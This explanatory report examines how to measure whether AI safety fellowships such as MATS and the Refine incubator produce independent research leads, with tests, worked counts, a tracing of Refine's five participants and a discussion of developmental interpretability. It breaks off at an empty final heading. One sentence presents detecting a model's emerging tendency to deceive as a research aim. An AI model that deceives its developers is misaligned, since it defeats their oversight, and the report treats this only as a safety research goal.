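# Measuring whether programs create independent AI safety research leads

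## What an independent research lead is, and why leads are hard to count

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or goals their makers never intended. Over the past few years, more than 20 fellowships have opened to train people for it, alongside incubators that help researchers start organizations and grants that pay individuals to work on their own. Many of the people who run and fund these programs hope some participants will become independent research leads. An independent research lead chooses the questions, secures the resources and directs the work, usually including other people's, without a more senior person setting the direction. The questions often belong to a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that can occupy several people for years.

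Programs can easily count their graduates, and most also count the graduates' papers and jobs. Leads are harder to count because no register of them exists, people disagree about who qualifies, most become leads years after their program has ended, and some would have become leads without it.

### How a program works

MATS, a large fellowship that has run since the winter of 2021-22, is a typical example. As MATS (2026) described it in January, applicants fill in a general form in an hour or two, and those who advance face some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentors they want. Successful applicants then spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project under a mentor, typically a researcher at an AI company or a safety nonprofit. A research manager on the MATS staff helps them plan the project and deal with obstacles. Fellows write a research plan and present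 their results at a symposium. They can then receive a further 6 to 12 months of funding, which MATS awards based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far. About 75 percent of fellows continue into this extension, when MATS expects them to work with high autonomy. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical fellows.

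A fellow usually begins on a question that a mentor proposed or at least approved, and can show independence mainly in the extension. Other programs are similar. In OpenAI's pilot fellowship, for example, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, outside researchers work closely with the company's mentors. In August 2026 MATS added a different kind of program, a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. One of its tracks is only for people founding a new agenda or organization.

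### Why the supply of leads matters

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed. The technical organizations said they were short of senior people who could supervise. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even well-funded organizations hire very selectively and prefer people who can set an agenda and work with little guidance from the first day. Teichman concluded that current demand is strongest for people who carry out experiments on existing agendas, but that a program might do more good by producing people who set new ones.

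Meanwhile, the supply of juniors is growing fast. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post announcing a new residency at Kairos and Constellation, estimates that research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. The figure is a projection across 20 named programs, from part-time ones to the Anthropic Fellows Program, based on public and private information and extrapolation from data that end in late 2024. It probably counts some people twice, because the usual career path the post describes includes several of these programs. Even so, if one senior researcher could supervise four juniors, 2,000 fellows would need 500 supervisors, in a field the post puts at a few thousand researchers.

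Both sources have a stake in the question. Teichman called his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS's work is to supply what his interviewees lacked. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) gathered the available writing on hiring in the field and noted that much of it came from MATS. She found anecdotes but no systematic data on leaders and founders. She also pointed out that a shortage could go unnoticed, because when an organization cannot find a leader, one of its researchers may take the job out of duty, and the post then looks filled from the outside.

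### Five tests, from weak to strong

To count leads, an evaluator needs a version of the definition that they can check using a list of alumni and some public records. Five such tests are feasible, and each requires a stronger kind of achievement than the last.

The weakest test is first authorship on a question of one's own, as shown by the byline and any statement of who contributed what. But in machine learning the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, who may not have chosen the question. In the Anthropic stream of MATS's *Autumn 2026* program, mentors pitch projects in an opening session (fellows may pitch too), and a mentor who pitches a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. The work usually ends in a first-author or co-first-author paper for the fellow. Mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks say they will assign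 the direction, while a biosecurity mentor in the same cohort gives fellows wide latitude to pick their own project. Two first-author papers from one cohort can therefore reflect very different amounts of independence. A program could also raise its score just by encouraging mentors to list fellows first. And the test misses people who cannot publish. When MATS announced the Residency, it said that many of its strongest candidates have done their best work in confidence or outside formal publication.

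Winning a grant in one's own name is a harder test, since a funder has to believe in the applicant. British universities already use a similar test. Guidance for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research, defines independent researchers as people employed to do "self-directed research" rather than to carry out someone else's program (REF, 2019). The funding bodies expected that most postdoctoral assistants on project grants would not qualify. REF 2029 keeps the definition, and its *Research fellowships demonstrating research independence* lists competitive fellowships whose funders confirm that they require or support independence. Under the earlier rules, Bournemouth University's first indicator of independence was leading a project as principal investigator.

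Using grants to identify independent leads can inflate the count in AI safety, because the program itself often awards the grant. More than 80 percent of the fellows who apply for a MATS extension get one, so a program that counted extensions as grants would classify most of those fellows as independent. Grant requirements can also discourage independence. The US National Academies once warned that reviewers wanted preliminary results before they would fund anyone, which pushed new investigators back toward the work of the laboratories that had trained them. The grant test also misses salaried company researchers, who have no reason to apply for grants, however much freedom they have.

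Supervising other people's research is the criterion that most directly matches the shortage Teichman's interviewees described. Lists of program mentors, thesis records and last authorship on papers all give evidence of it, and an alumnus who returns as a mentor is an especially clear case. But supervision varies widely in extent, and the criterion would count someone who spends an hour a week with an intern on a question set by the supervisor's own manager. It would also exclude a theorist who works alone, however original the theory, and someone who directs a large body of work by AI agents but has no junior staff. That last case may become common if the interviewees are right that skill at orchestrating AI systems will matter more within two to five years.

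Heading a team or an organization usually means having secured money as well as people, and it is the easiest of the stronger tests to check because websites, company registers and funding announcements record it. The count also depends on how the test is worded. In January 2026 MATS reported that around 10 percent of its alumni had co-founded AI safety organizations or research teams, and in August it again gave 10 percent, but for co-founders of active AI safety start-ups. A two-person nonprofit adds two leads to such a count, while a team of forty under one director adds one. Zurek's reluctant manager also passes the test, but a senior researcher who sets a group's direction and leaves someone else to run it does not.

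The strongest test is whether a person has originated an agenda that others take up. The Refine incubator set itself a target of this kind. Evidence would include papers by people with no tie to the originator, teams that form around the idea, and funders who invite proposals on it. This test is harder to game, though a researcher can rename an old direction or count uptake by former students and colleagues. It misses agendas that stay inside a company. It also misses a great deal of real leadership, because a person can take over an existing agenda and steer it well without having originated one.

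Someone can pass a harder test of being a research lead without passing the easier ones. MATS sorts people in the field into three types, and each type tends to pass different tests. Iterators run experiments quickly on established agendas, so they collect first authorships, and the experienced ones supervise. Connectors create new lines of research, so they are the natural candidates for the agenda test. Amplifiers manage projects and people and support others' research, and they may well head an organization without having chosen a research question. Teichman reported that iterators are still the most in demand, but that most of the technical organizations he interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. He added that most organizations have one connector, the founder, and that everyone else iterates. If so, the agenda test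 would identify only about one lead per organization.

### Reading independence from publications

Academic evaluators have faced the same problem for longer. Hiring panels often say they look for independence, but they often judge it badly. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, cite research in which evaluators tended to call women dependent on their supervisors and men independent, even when the men had followed their supervisors' lines of work. The European Research Council, a large public funder, expects applicants for its starting grants to have at least one paper without their doctoral supervisor as co-author. Van den Besselaar and Sandström call this rule "easy to play", and a supervisor who knows it can help a student meet it by staying off one paper.

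Their alternative compares a researcher's whole record with the supervisor's. It has four parts:

- C, the supervisor's centrality in the researcher's network of co-authors. It is high when the supervisor has links to the other well-connected people in it.
- K, the supervisor's clustering coefficient in that network. It is high when the supervisor belongs to one tight clique and has few ties to the rest, which suggests that the researcher has built connections elsewhere.
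- P, the share of the researcher's papers without the supervisor.
- T, the share of the researcher's topics in which the supervisor is not active. To find topics, the method groups papers that cite the same earlier work. The similarity of two papers is the number of references they share, divided by the square root of the product of the lengths of their reference lists.

The score is then

independence = [(1 − C) + K + P + 2T] / 4.

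Van den Besselaar and Sandström tried this on four researchers, two from each of two scientific specialties. Their universities had once considered all four very promising. The two who became full professors scored 0.89 and 0.76. The two who left for industry scored 0.33 and 0.13, although their papers had more citations. One of those who left had no supervisor as a coauthor on a quarter of their papers, which was enough to satisfy the funder's rule. But every one of those papers was on a topic where the supervisors had been publishing for years, so T was zero.

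The two authors described their test on four people as a demonstration, not a validation. The scale was also fitted to this small sample. They doubled the weight of T because it never rose above 0.5 in the sample, but T can reach 1, so a researcher with wholly separate topics could score as high as 1.25. A more awkward problem for AI safety is that the measure was checked against whether people became professors. Moving to a company counted as the bad outcome, but many people who direct AI safety research work at companies. The measure also needs a body of published papers, and the two authors expected it to fail in fields where people mostly write alone, as some alignment theorists do. There are few alternatives, however. *Approaches and tools to measure individual-level research experience, activities, and outcomes*, a 2025 review, finds that most publication-based measures still focus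 on productivity.

### One cohort, five counts

The number of independent leads an evaluator counts depends heavily on the test used. Suppose a cohort of 20 people goes through a program, and an evaluator who knows everything about them assesses them five years later.

| Position after five years | People | First author | Own grant | Supervises | Heads a team | Agenda others use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
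| Out of research, or engineers on others' projects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff researchers with a first-author paper | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers working alone on small grants | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company researchers who supervise interns | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Professor with a research group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Manager who co-founded a nonprofit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
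| Founder whose agenda other groups adopted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head of a company team, all work confidential | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lone theorist on a grant, whose ideas others adopted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The program could truthfully advertise that 60 percent or 10 percent of its alumni became leads, depending on the test. The strict authorship count of 12 would drop to 9 if mentors chose the question for three of the five staff researchers. The grant test and the supervision test each count 6 leads, but only three people pass both, and only the founder passes every test.

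By the plain definition, three of the 20 are clearly leads: the professor, the founder and the head of the company team. The theorist and the two grant-holders who work alone choose their own questions and secure their own money, so the count is six if a lead doesn't have to direct other people. The manager directs people and has money but didn't choose a research question. No public record shows what the head of the company team does, so an outside evaluator would miss one of the three clear leads.

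### Leads with the program minus leads without it

A program's effect is the number of leads that exist with it minus the number that would exist without it, so the count of three would not measure that effect even if everyone accepted it. The second number is the counterfactual. It depends on what would have happened to the same people and the same jobs if the program had never run, which nobody can observe. An added lead is someone who would not have become a lead without the program, and an accurate cost per lead has to divide the program's cost by the number of added leads.

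People use the word "counterfactual" for two different questions and often answer one as if it were the other. The first is whether the fellow would have become a research lead without the program. The second is whether someone equally good would have filled the place if this fellow hadn't.

The MATS Residency application includes a short question about what the applicant would do if MATS did not offer them a place. The answer is worth recording because it is written before the outcome is known. However, applicants want to get in and may guess that "exactly the same research" is the wrong answer. Their answers also do not show who else might have done the work.

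Without the program, the fellow who heads the company team might have gone into another field, and the company would have appointed a runner-up. If the fellow does work worth 10 units a year and the runner-up would have done 8, safety research gains 2 units a year. If the runner-up finds another job in safety, the gain grows by the value of their work there. The total could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 10 units, depending on what the runner-up does, and the evaluator doesn't know who that is. The evidence on how easily employers can find a runner-up differs by seniority. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, research postings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, but Teichman's interviewees could not find enough people able to supervise. A new junior researcher may thus mostly displace another one, while a new lead is more likely to fill a position that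 would have stayed empty.

The question changes for a person who founds a new team, because the founder created the position and no runner-up was waiting to fill it. Without the founder, there would usually be no team, or a similar one would form later. The team also creates jobs for other people. This is one reason Ryan Kidd of MATS, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, credits founders with multiplier effects. But not everything a new organization does is a gain, because the founder uses grant money and hires from a small pool of experienced people that other teams would have drawn on.

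The personal question is also more pressing for founders, who tend to be determined people. *AI safety undervalues founders* addresses the objection that great founders make things happen regardless. Kidd grants that many succeed without an incubator, but points to the record of Y Combinator, the best-known incubator for technology start-ups. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Y Combinator selects its founders from a very large pool of applicants, so its record alone cannot separate the incubator's effect from the effect of selection.

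### Selection, speed-up and lag

The difficulty with Y Combinator is an example of a selection effect, the part of alumni success that comes from picking people who would have succeeded anyway. This effect could be large in AI safety. Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, puts its own rate at around 3 percent. At that rate, a cohort of 20 is chosen from almost 670 applicants. If the selectors have any skill, those 20 will include more future leads than 20 applicants chosen at random, even if the program teaches them nothing. Selection can happen again when a program extends some fellowships. MATS fellows who win an extension will probably do better afterward than those who do not, but MATS picked them for the quality of their work, so the gap between the groups does not measure what the extra months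 taught.

Zurek notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, so programs reject some strong applicants. This is bad for the field, but an evaluator can learn from how the rejected applicants fared.

Speed-up is a program's effect on someone who would have become a lead anyway, but later. Suppose that, of the three clear leads in the invented cohort, the professor would have had the same career at the same pace without the program, the founder would never have founded anything, and the head of the company team would have got there in year six instead of year four. (The earlier supposition was different, because in it the team head left for another field.) In year five there are three leads with the program and one without, a difference of two. In year eight the difference is one. The founder is an added lead in both years. The team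 head is not a new lead, but the program gave them two extra years of leadership, which may be valuable if those years matter more than later ones.

A program's effect on leadership can take years to appear. In van den Besselaar and Sandström's small sample, the decisive career moment came about nine years after the doctorate, and the first MATS fellows finished less than five years ago. The five tests also take different amounts of time. A first-author paper can appear within a year of the program, while an agenda has to be developed before strangers can adopt it. Evaluating the 2026 fellows soon therefore means accepting a weak test, because a strong one would mean waiting into the 2030s. Watching the fellows more closely during the program does not remove the need to wait. Teichman's interviewees complained that three-month projects are often too short to tell a truly independent researcher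 from one who does well only under close supervision.

In the meantime, programs report what they can see early. Pivotal publishes its fellows' satisfaction scores, but adds that they "could be easily gamed" and are not research impact. MATS says in its Residency announcement that it has "accelerated" more than 630 researchers. Read literally, this means MATS sped up everyone who attended, and checking that would require knowing when each person would have reached the same point without MATS.

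## The Refine incubator: a target of new agendas and a score of 0 out of 5

The Refine incubator aimed to create new research agendas, the hardest of the five tests, and its director reported that none of the five participants passed. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, ran it once, from August to October 2022. Adam Shimi, who designed and directed it, scored the cohort within weeks of the end. Four years have passed, so an evaluator can assess the same five people again and see how much the result depends on when they are assessed.

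Refine trained people for conceptual alignment research, which tries to establish what would make a very capable AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. This research relies mostly on argument and mathematics and does not involve experiments on AI models.

### Three months without assigned mentors

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that no existing approach looked like a full solution, so the field needed more people trying very different ones. He thought the usual training worked against this because programs such as MATS paired newcomers with established researchers, and the newcomers absorbed their mentors' way of seeing the problem along with their knowledge. People who started alone kept their own ideas but got almost no feedback, because feedback came mainly from researchers they had not yet met.

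Shimi's solution was to act as a single generalist mentor, commenting on every idea without steering anyone toward a topic of his own. Participants first read five posts by established researchers. They spent the first week on the history and philosophy of science and the second on what anyone can know about the alignment problem. For the remaining ten weeks, they proposed ideas and discussed each one's assumptions, interesting parts and failings with Shimi. If an idea had no clear way forward, the participant wrote it up and began another. Otherwise, they repeated the process with any new directions the discussion had opened. At the end, Shimi would help participants apply for grants or jobs, and five outside researchers had agreed to read at least some of the work and say whether it excited them.

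The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that often supports individual AI safety researchers, paid for the program. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing, and did not have to work on Conjecture's own research.

The trait Shimi most wanted in applicants was relentless resourcefulness, the investor Paul Graham's phrase for people who keep trying new angles until they solve a problem. Access to unusual ideas came second. Understanding of alignment came last, since he assumed that anyone who applied had a minimum of it. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already had deep contact with the field, two had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it, so Refine's results partly reflect the knowledge and skills they already had.

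### Zero out of five, and a perfect exit survey

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, which Shimi published in November 2022, defines the target as more conceptual researchers "with their own radically different agendas". His examples included John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, each known for a distinct approach. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were close to established approaches. Another was still building a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping other people do research), and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. Nobody had a radically different agenda, so Shimi scored the pilot 0 out of 5 and called it a failure on its original metric.

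The score of zero depends on which statement of the goal an evaluator uses. When Shimi opened applications, he said that participants should end the program with one bet promising enough to justify funding for about six more months. The two people with bets of their own may well have met that goal. Shimi instead held the cohort to the word "radically", a harder and vaguer standard, and he applied it himself. He had less reason than most directors to flatter his program, because he had already decided against a second cohort and wanted to return to research. He did not publish separate verdicts from the five outside researchers. He reported that several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but that others had been negative and some participants had already been working in the field.

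Shimi also reported an exit survey, which would give the program a perfect score if used alone. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done by default.

The two results do not conflict, because someone can benefit from the program without originating an agenda. The survey measured whether people valued three paid months with time to think, regular feedback and new contacts. Shimi also reported that the participants became more productive, got to know many researchers and published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

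The survey is also weak evidence that Refine beat the alternatives. Participants compared it with an imagined alternative use of the same three months, and they answered just as the program ended. The organization surveying them had offered to help them find funding or work, possibly at Conjecture itself, and Shimi did not say whether the answers were anonymous.

### What Shimi thought went wrong

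Shimi blamed a lack of optimization. At each stage, he thought, he had made choices that did not serve the target.

Shimi had advertised on websites, Slack groups and Discord servers popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that supplied many early AI safety researchers. The applicants were alike in many ways, and attracting a linguist or a sociologist would have required deliberate outreach. The cohort varied in nationality, with four continental Europeans, one Southeast Asian and no Britons or Americans, but its members had found Refine through the same few channels. He noted that PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits from other disciplines, had also had trouble recruiting from the social sciences.

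His choice of people was another problem. He later listed four traits that people need to do independent conceptual work straight after a program. They must want to start at once, cope with the emotional and material hardship of working alone, generate their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the five did well on these traits, but all of them needed to improve on at least one. The traits only partly match the three ranked criteria he had used for selection, none of which directly concerned whether an applicant could live with an uncertain income.

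The teaching had consisted mostly of discussing two of Shimi's ideas and giving feedback. He now thought participants should have started by building a detailed model of the alignment problem. He would have given them explicit exercises and a quick tour of the state of the art, and had them look for as many holes as possible in existing models. Instead, he had spent much of his effort as a mentor translating ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

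This last correction conflicts with the program's design. Shimi had kept the teaching short because people who learn the established approaches tend to reproduce them, yet two of the five participants ended up near established approaches anyway. If he was right that participants needed more grounding, a second cohort that got it might have done better research that was no more original. Nobody has tested this, because Conjecture never ran a second cohort.

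### Whether it was the right target

By the time he wrote the retrospective, Shimi also doubted the target. A program meant to produce people who find new directions leaves the hard questions to those people, including what has to happen for alignment to succeed and who is suited to the work. He thought this could be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if the director had no ideas of his own. But Shimi had a plan, which his epistemology team at Conjecture was working on. Other programs had also appeared since he conceived Refine, when he could find nothing in person for people outside the United States.

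An evaluator who shares this doubt would ask whether participants did useful work of any kind, and Shimi expected most or all of them to do so.

In May 2024, commenters discussed Refine again under *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a MATS post about what employers and funders wanted. One considered Refine more of a success than Shimi did and found it a bit harsh to judge the program only by new research directions. This commenter expected very few of those even from a program that did everything right, and thought the most common kind of success would be a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, two of the five fellows had succeeded. Another commenter preferred to ask established researchers whether the fellows seemed well on the way to promising new directions. Both thought Refine had been too short, but the first warned that a longer program would demand much more of whoever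 ran it, since it could keep people from places where they would get more done. In the same comments, MATS said that it wanted to support novel ideas too, "but we aren't Refine", and that people who open new lines of research take a long time to have an impact.

Refine's score of 0 out of 5 is strong evidence only against very high success rates. If a program gave each participant a 10 percent chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be a remarkable achievement, the chance that all five failed would still be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. If each had a 20 percent chance, all five would fail 33 percent of the time. The true rate would have to be about 45 percent before the chance of scoring 0 out of 5 fell to 1 in 20. At a rate of 10 percent, a program would need 29 participants to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

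Shimi also had no similar figures to compare his score of zero with. When a reader of the retrospective asked whether anyone had statistics on conceptual researchers from MATS or similar programs, he said he knew of none.

### Where the five participants went

Shimi did not say which participant had which outcome, so an outsider has to trace all five from public records.

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit. LessWrong's *Organization Updates* dates its announcement to April 19, 2023, about six months after Refine ended. The announcement, *Orthogonal*, described several people who intended to work there full time. The main agenda was QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals), which tries to define an AI system's goal entirely in mathematics by pointing to pieces of data that a human user produced. The system then has to work out from that data what the human would want.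 A computer with unlimited computing power that pursued this goal should act well, and the remaining task would be to design a real system that comes close enough. *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, gives the mathematics in full.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a catalogue of active research directions, gives QACI its own entry. The entry names Leake and Julia Persson, estimates between 1 and 10 full-time workers, and lists $55,000 in publicly announced funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It describes QACI as a relative of an older proposal called HCH, so a strict judge might still deny that the agenda is radically different. QACI is similar in size to the agendas Shimi had held up as models, including Kosoy's, for which the review estimates three full-time workers, and Steve Byrnes's, for which it estimates one. Leake's forum profile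 gives the role of co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, but the profile is undated, so it doesn't show whether the organization is still active.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel reached a leading position more slowly. In October 2023 he was one of three core members of Timaeus, a new organization that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. He handled strategy and outreach while studying for a doctorate. Jesse Hoogland was executive director, and the agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Gietelink Oldenziel is now executive director of Iliad, a nonprofit for mostly theoretical alignment research that started in May 2025 and had 15 to 20 full-time staff by the late summer of 2026. Iliad has an internal research team and incubates other research organizations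 and an academic journal. It also trains researchers, so it faces the same measurement problem as Refine, which Gietelink Oldenziel attended. About 68 people attended the first three runs of its four-week course, and Iliad (2026) announced three extra fellowship cohorts before the end of the year.

Linda Linsefors has worked on field-building. Remmelt Ellen describes coordinating AI Safety Camp with her. He helped launch the program, in which people try out research by joining a project team. For its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp said that Linsefors would take a break from organizing and stay on as an advisor. Her work may have helped many researchers, but it counts toward none of the five tests unless an evaluator treats the camp as a research organization.

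AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* lists two posts that Paul Bricman wrote around the time of the program, including a proposal for tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones. It also lists four from the same period by Chin Ze Shen, who posts as "zeshen", including one that treats AI safety as an engineering safety problem. The list doesn't cover later jobs, and someone who joined a company or worked in private might not appear on it. An evaluator relying on it should record both people's outcomes as unknown, since counting them as failures would bias the total downward.

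### The same cohort, counted twice

The table applies the five tests to these records. The 2026 column counts anyone who met the test at any time since 2022, and people with no evidence either way do not add to the count.

| Test | November 2022 | December 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author on a question of their own, if forum posts count | At least 3 | At least 4 | Leake's writing on QACI |
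| Own grant | None known | 1 or 2 | Leake's funding, and Gietelink Oldenziel's if a grant to a team counts |
| Supervises research | None known | 1 or 2 | Leake at Orthogonal, and Gietelink Oldenziel if directing an organization counts |
| Heads a team or organization | None known | 2 | Orthogonal and Iliad |
| Agenda that others use | 0 | 0 or 1 | QACI, if a colleague at Orthogonal counts as "others" |

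Refine would have done respectably on the authorship test on the day it ended. Participants had no assigned mentors and chose their own questions, so there is little reason to worry that a first author was carrying out someone else's idea. The result does depend on whether forum posts count, because a rule that required published papers would exclude all 25 posts.

The number of Refine participants who head an organization shows the lag most clearly. It was zero in November 2022 and one at the end of April 2023, and it is now two. A year after Refine, Gietelink Oldenziel was a core member of Timaeus but did not head it, so a one-year follow-up, which many programs would consider patient, would have missed half of the current total.

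Leake meets the plain definition of an independent research lead from 2023, having chosen the question, found money and directed work that at least one other person joined. Gietelink Oldenziel heads a much larger organization, Iliad, but its public descriptions of his work are more about its growth and network than its research questions, so it is less certain that he sets a research direction. That makes one or two leads out of five. The number could fall if an organization closes or a lead takes a staff job. A program that counts everyone who has ever led will report a larger number than one that counts only current leads, and the gap will widen as its alumni get older.

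Shimi's own target was new agendas, and Refine may have produced almost none. QACI is the only candidate, and judging whether it is different enough, or good enough to matter, requires assessing the agenda itself rather than anyone's career record.

### Why the later successes cannot measure Refine's effect

Two organizations are an impressive result for five people, but both could reflect selection rather than Refine's influence, because Shimi chose people for being relentlessly resourceful, the quality that investors look for in founders.

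The evidence for Refine's influence is strongest for Orthogonal, which appeared soon afterward. Leake's announcement cites Conjecture's policy on handling sensitive research as a sensible precedent, so contact with the company may have influenced Orthogonal, though Conjecture had published the policy and anyone could have copied it. Leake also wrote that Orthogonal largely shared the view of AI risk held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much older organization. Leake was living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also paid for Refine. Shimi's promised help with applications might have led to the grant, or the fund might have supported Leake anyway.

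Credit for Timaeus is hard to divide between Refine and MATS. Hoogland had come through MATS, and the main backers of the $142,000 grant that paid for Timaeus's first stage included Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's mentor there, and Ryan Kidd of MATS. MATS can fairly list Timaeus as an organization co-founded by one of its alumni, but if Conjecture did the same for Refine, a reader adding up the two lists would count Timaeus twice. Iliad came two and a half years after Refine, and its director of education credits the breadth of its course to a network that Gietelink Oldenziel built "over the years". Shimi said that Refine had considerably expanded its participants' networks, but nobody can say how much of Gietelink Oldenziel's dates from Refine's three months.

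Refine may therefore have added neither, one or both of the two leads. It may also have only sped up Leake's path, since he might have founded Orthogonal a year or so later without it. The exit survey is the only direct evidence about what would have happened without Refine, and it can't settle the question because participants compared Refine with their other plans for the same few months, not with the careers they would have had.

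Counting leads later gives better evidence of who became one but makes it harder to tell why. In November 2022, an evaluator could separate Refine's influence from others fairly well because little else had happened to the participants since August, but none of them were leads yet. By 2026 some were, after four years in which other colleagues, grants and programs had also shaped them.

Records of how the rejected applicants fared would help separate Refine's influence from Shimi's skill at choosing people, but his retrospective doesn't include the number of applicants or their names.

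## Grading the agendas instead of counting the leads

As with QACI, counting leads doesn't measure how valuable their agendas are. Two alumni can run teams of the same size while one pursues a sound idea that nobody else is working on and the other repeats what five other teams already do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an established approach has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and that if it is sound, each lead who works on it has an independent 30 percent chance of making it succeed. If the approach is sound and ten leads are already working on it, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will succeed, so ten more leads would raise the overall chance of success by only about half a percentage point. A single lead on a new approach with a 5 percent chance of being sound would add 1.5 points, assuming the same 30 percent chance of making a sound approach succeed. But if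 the new approach's chance of being sound is below about 1.8 percent, the ten extra leads on the established approach would add more, and few people could reliably tell a 5 percent idea from a 1 percent idea.

Programs already act on judgments like this. In early 2024 MATS decided that it was doing too much research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and planned to cut the topic's share of fellows' work from 44 to 35 percent. The founders of Resolution, a large alignment nonprofit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent, wrote that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". They were recruiting people for other bets, which gave them an incentive to think so.

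### Scores for plans and for projects

Halfway through the winter 2023-24 program, every MATS fellow had to submit a research plan. Each plan described a way AI could cause harm, explained how research could reduce that harm, and set out a project with specific, measurable goals. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans against a rubric, and the median score was 76 out of 100.

These grades can separate clear plans from muddled ones and reveal a cohort's weak spots. In summer 2023, when the average was 74, fellows lost the most points on the threat and on the case that their work would reduce it, and did better on the practical steps. But a grader can judge whether an argument is coherent without knowing whether the threat will turn out to matter, so a well-argued plan on a crowded topic could earn the same 76 as one on a neglected topic.

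A good grade may also reflect the mentor's idea. About a quarter of the summer 2023 fellows reported total creative control over their direction, about a quarter chose from a list or took a project the mentor assigned, and the rest were in between. Fellows with poor grades may have had good reason to put other work first. MATS used the grades to help decide which fellows to accept for the extension, so some fellows neglected their plans because they didn't want an extension, or because they already had funding and expected the grade to matter little. Some mentors also told fellows to get on with their research instead.

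MATS also asked the summer 2023 mentors how strongly they supported the research continuing. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if it stopped, a 5 meant they were on the fence, and a 1 meant stopping would be fine. Mentors gave 18 percent of projects a 10 and 28 percent a 9. MATS emphasized that 94 percent scored 7 or more. A reader objected that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure mainly showed that 6 percent had failed. One mentor then said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 without an obvious reason. The same score can therefore mean different things from different mentors, and MATS warned that mentors had their own standards and that some had not answered.

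The question asks about the project and not about the approach behind it. Mentors had usually shaped the projects, often within their own agendas, so a 10 could mean that the work was important or that the mentor wanted it done. The following winter, MATS asked instead whether the fellow should receive further support. The average was 8.1 both times, but the first figure rated research and the second rated people. (Whether either predicts a fellow's later career is a separate matter.)

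### Developmental interpretability and its own list of ways to fail

An agenda that has run for several years can face stricter tests than a ten-week project. Timaeus, which MATS alumnus Jesse Hoogland co-founded, is a useful case because its researchers wrote down early how their agenda could fail.

The agenda is based on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Many settings of the parameters produce the same behavior, and the theory measures how much the parameters can vary without changing it. The settings near the trained network whose loss is within a small amount ε of its own form a set, and as ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the data determine all d parameters, λ is d/2. Any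 direction in which the parameters can move without affecting the loss makes λ smaller. With two parameters u and v and a loss of (u + v)², for example, raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023) that enough of a network's internal structure forms in phase transitions, sudden reorganizations during training, for researchers to understand the network by studying these transitions one at a time. Researchers would detect them by tracking changes in quantities such as λ. Ideally, developers could then notice a dangerous capability or a tendency to deceive as it formed, and intervene or stop training.

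The proposal listed four ways its agenda could fail. Phase transitions might be too infrequent, with most structure growing gradually. They might be too frequent to sort through, or so large that each involved most of the network. Or the structures they produced might be too isolated from each other to explain the network as a whole. An agenda passes a test of falsifiability if an outsider could design an experiment that would refute it, and this one passed.

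Its central claim then changed. In February 2024 Timaeus reported hidden transitions in two small networks (3 million and 50,000 parameters) but found that they were not necessarily fast. The researchers switched to the term "developmental stages" and said they now expected enough important structure to form in discrete stages for the approach to work. The change was partly a correction, since the new wording fits the data better, but it also weakened the claim, because a slow stage is easier to find than a sudden transition and nobody put a number on "enough". A grader needs to compare dated versions of a claim to notice such a change.

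### Whether the results survived

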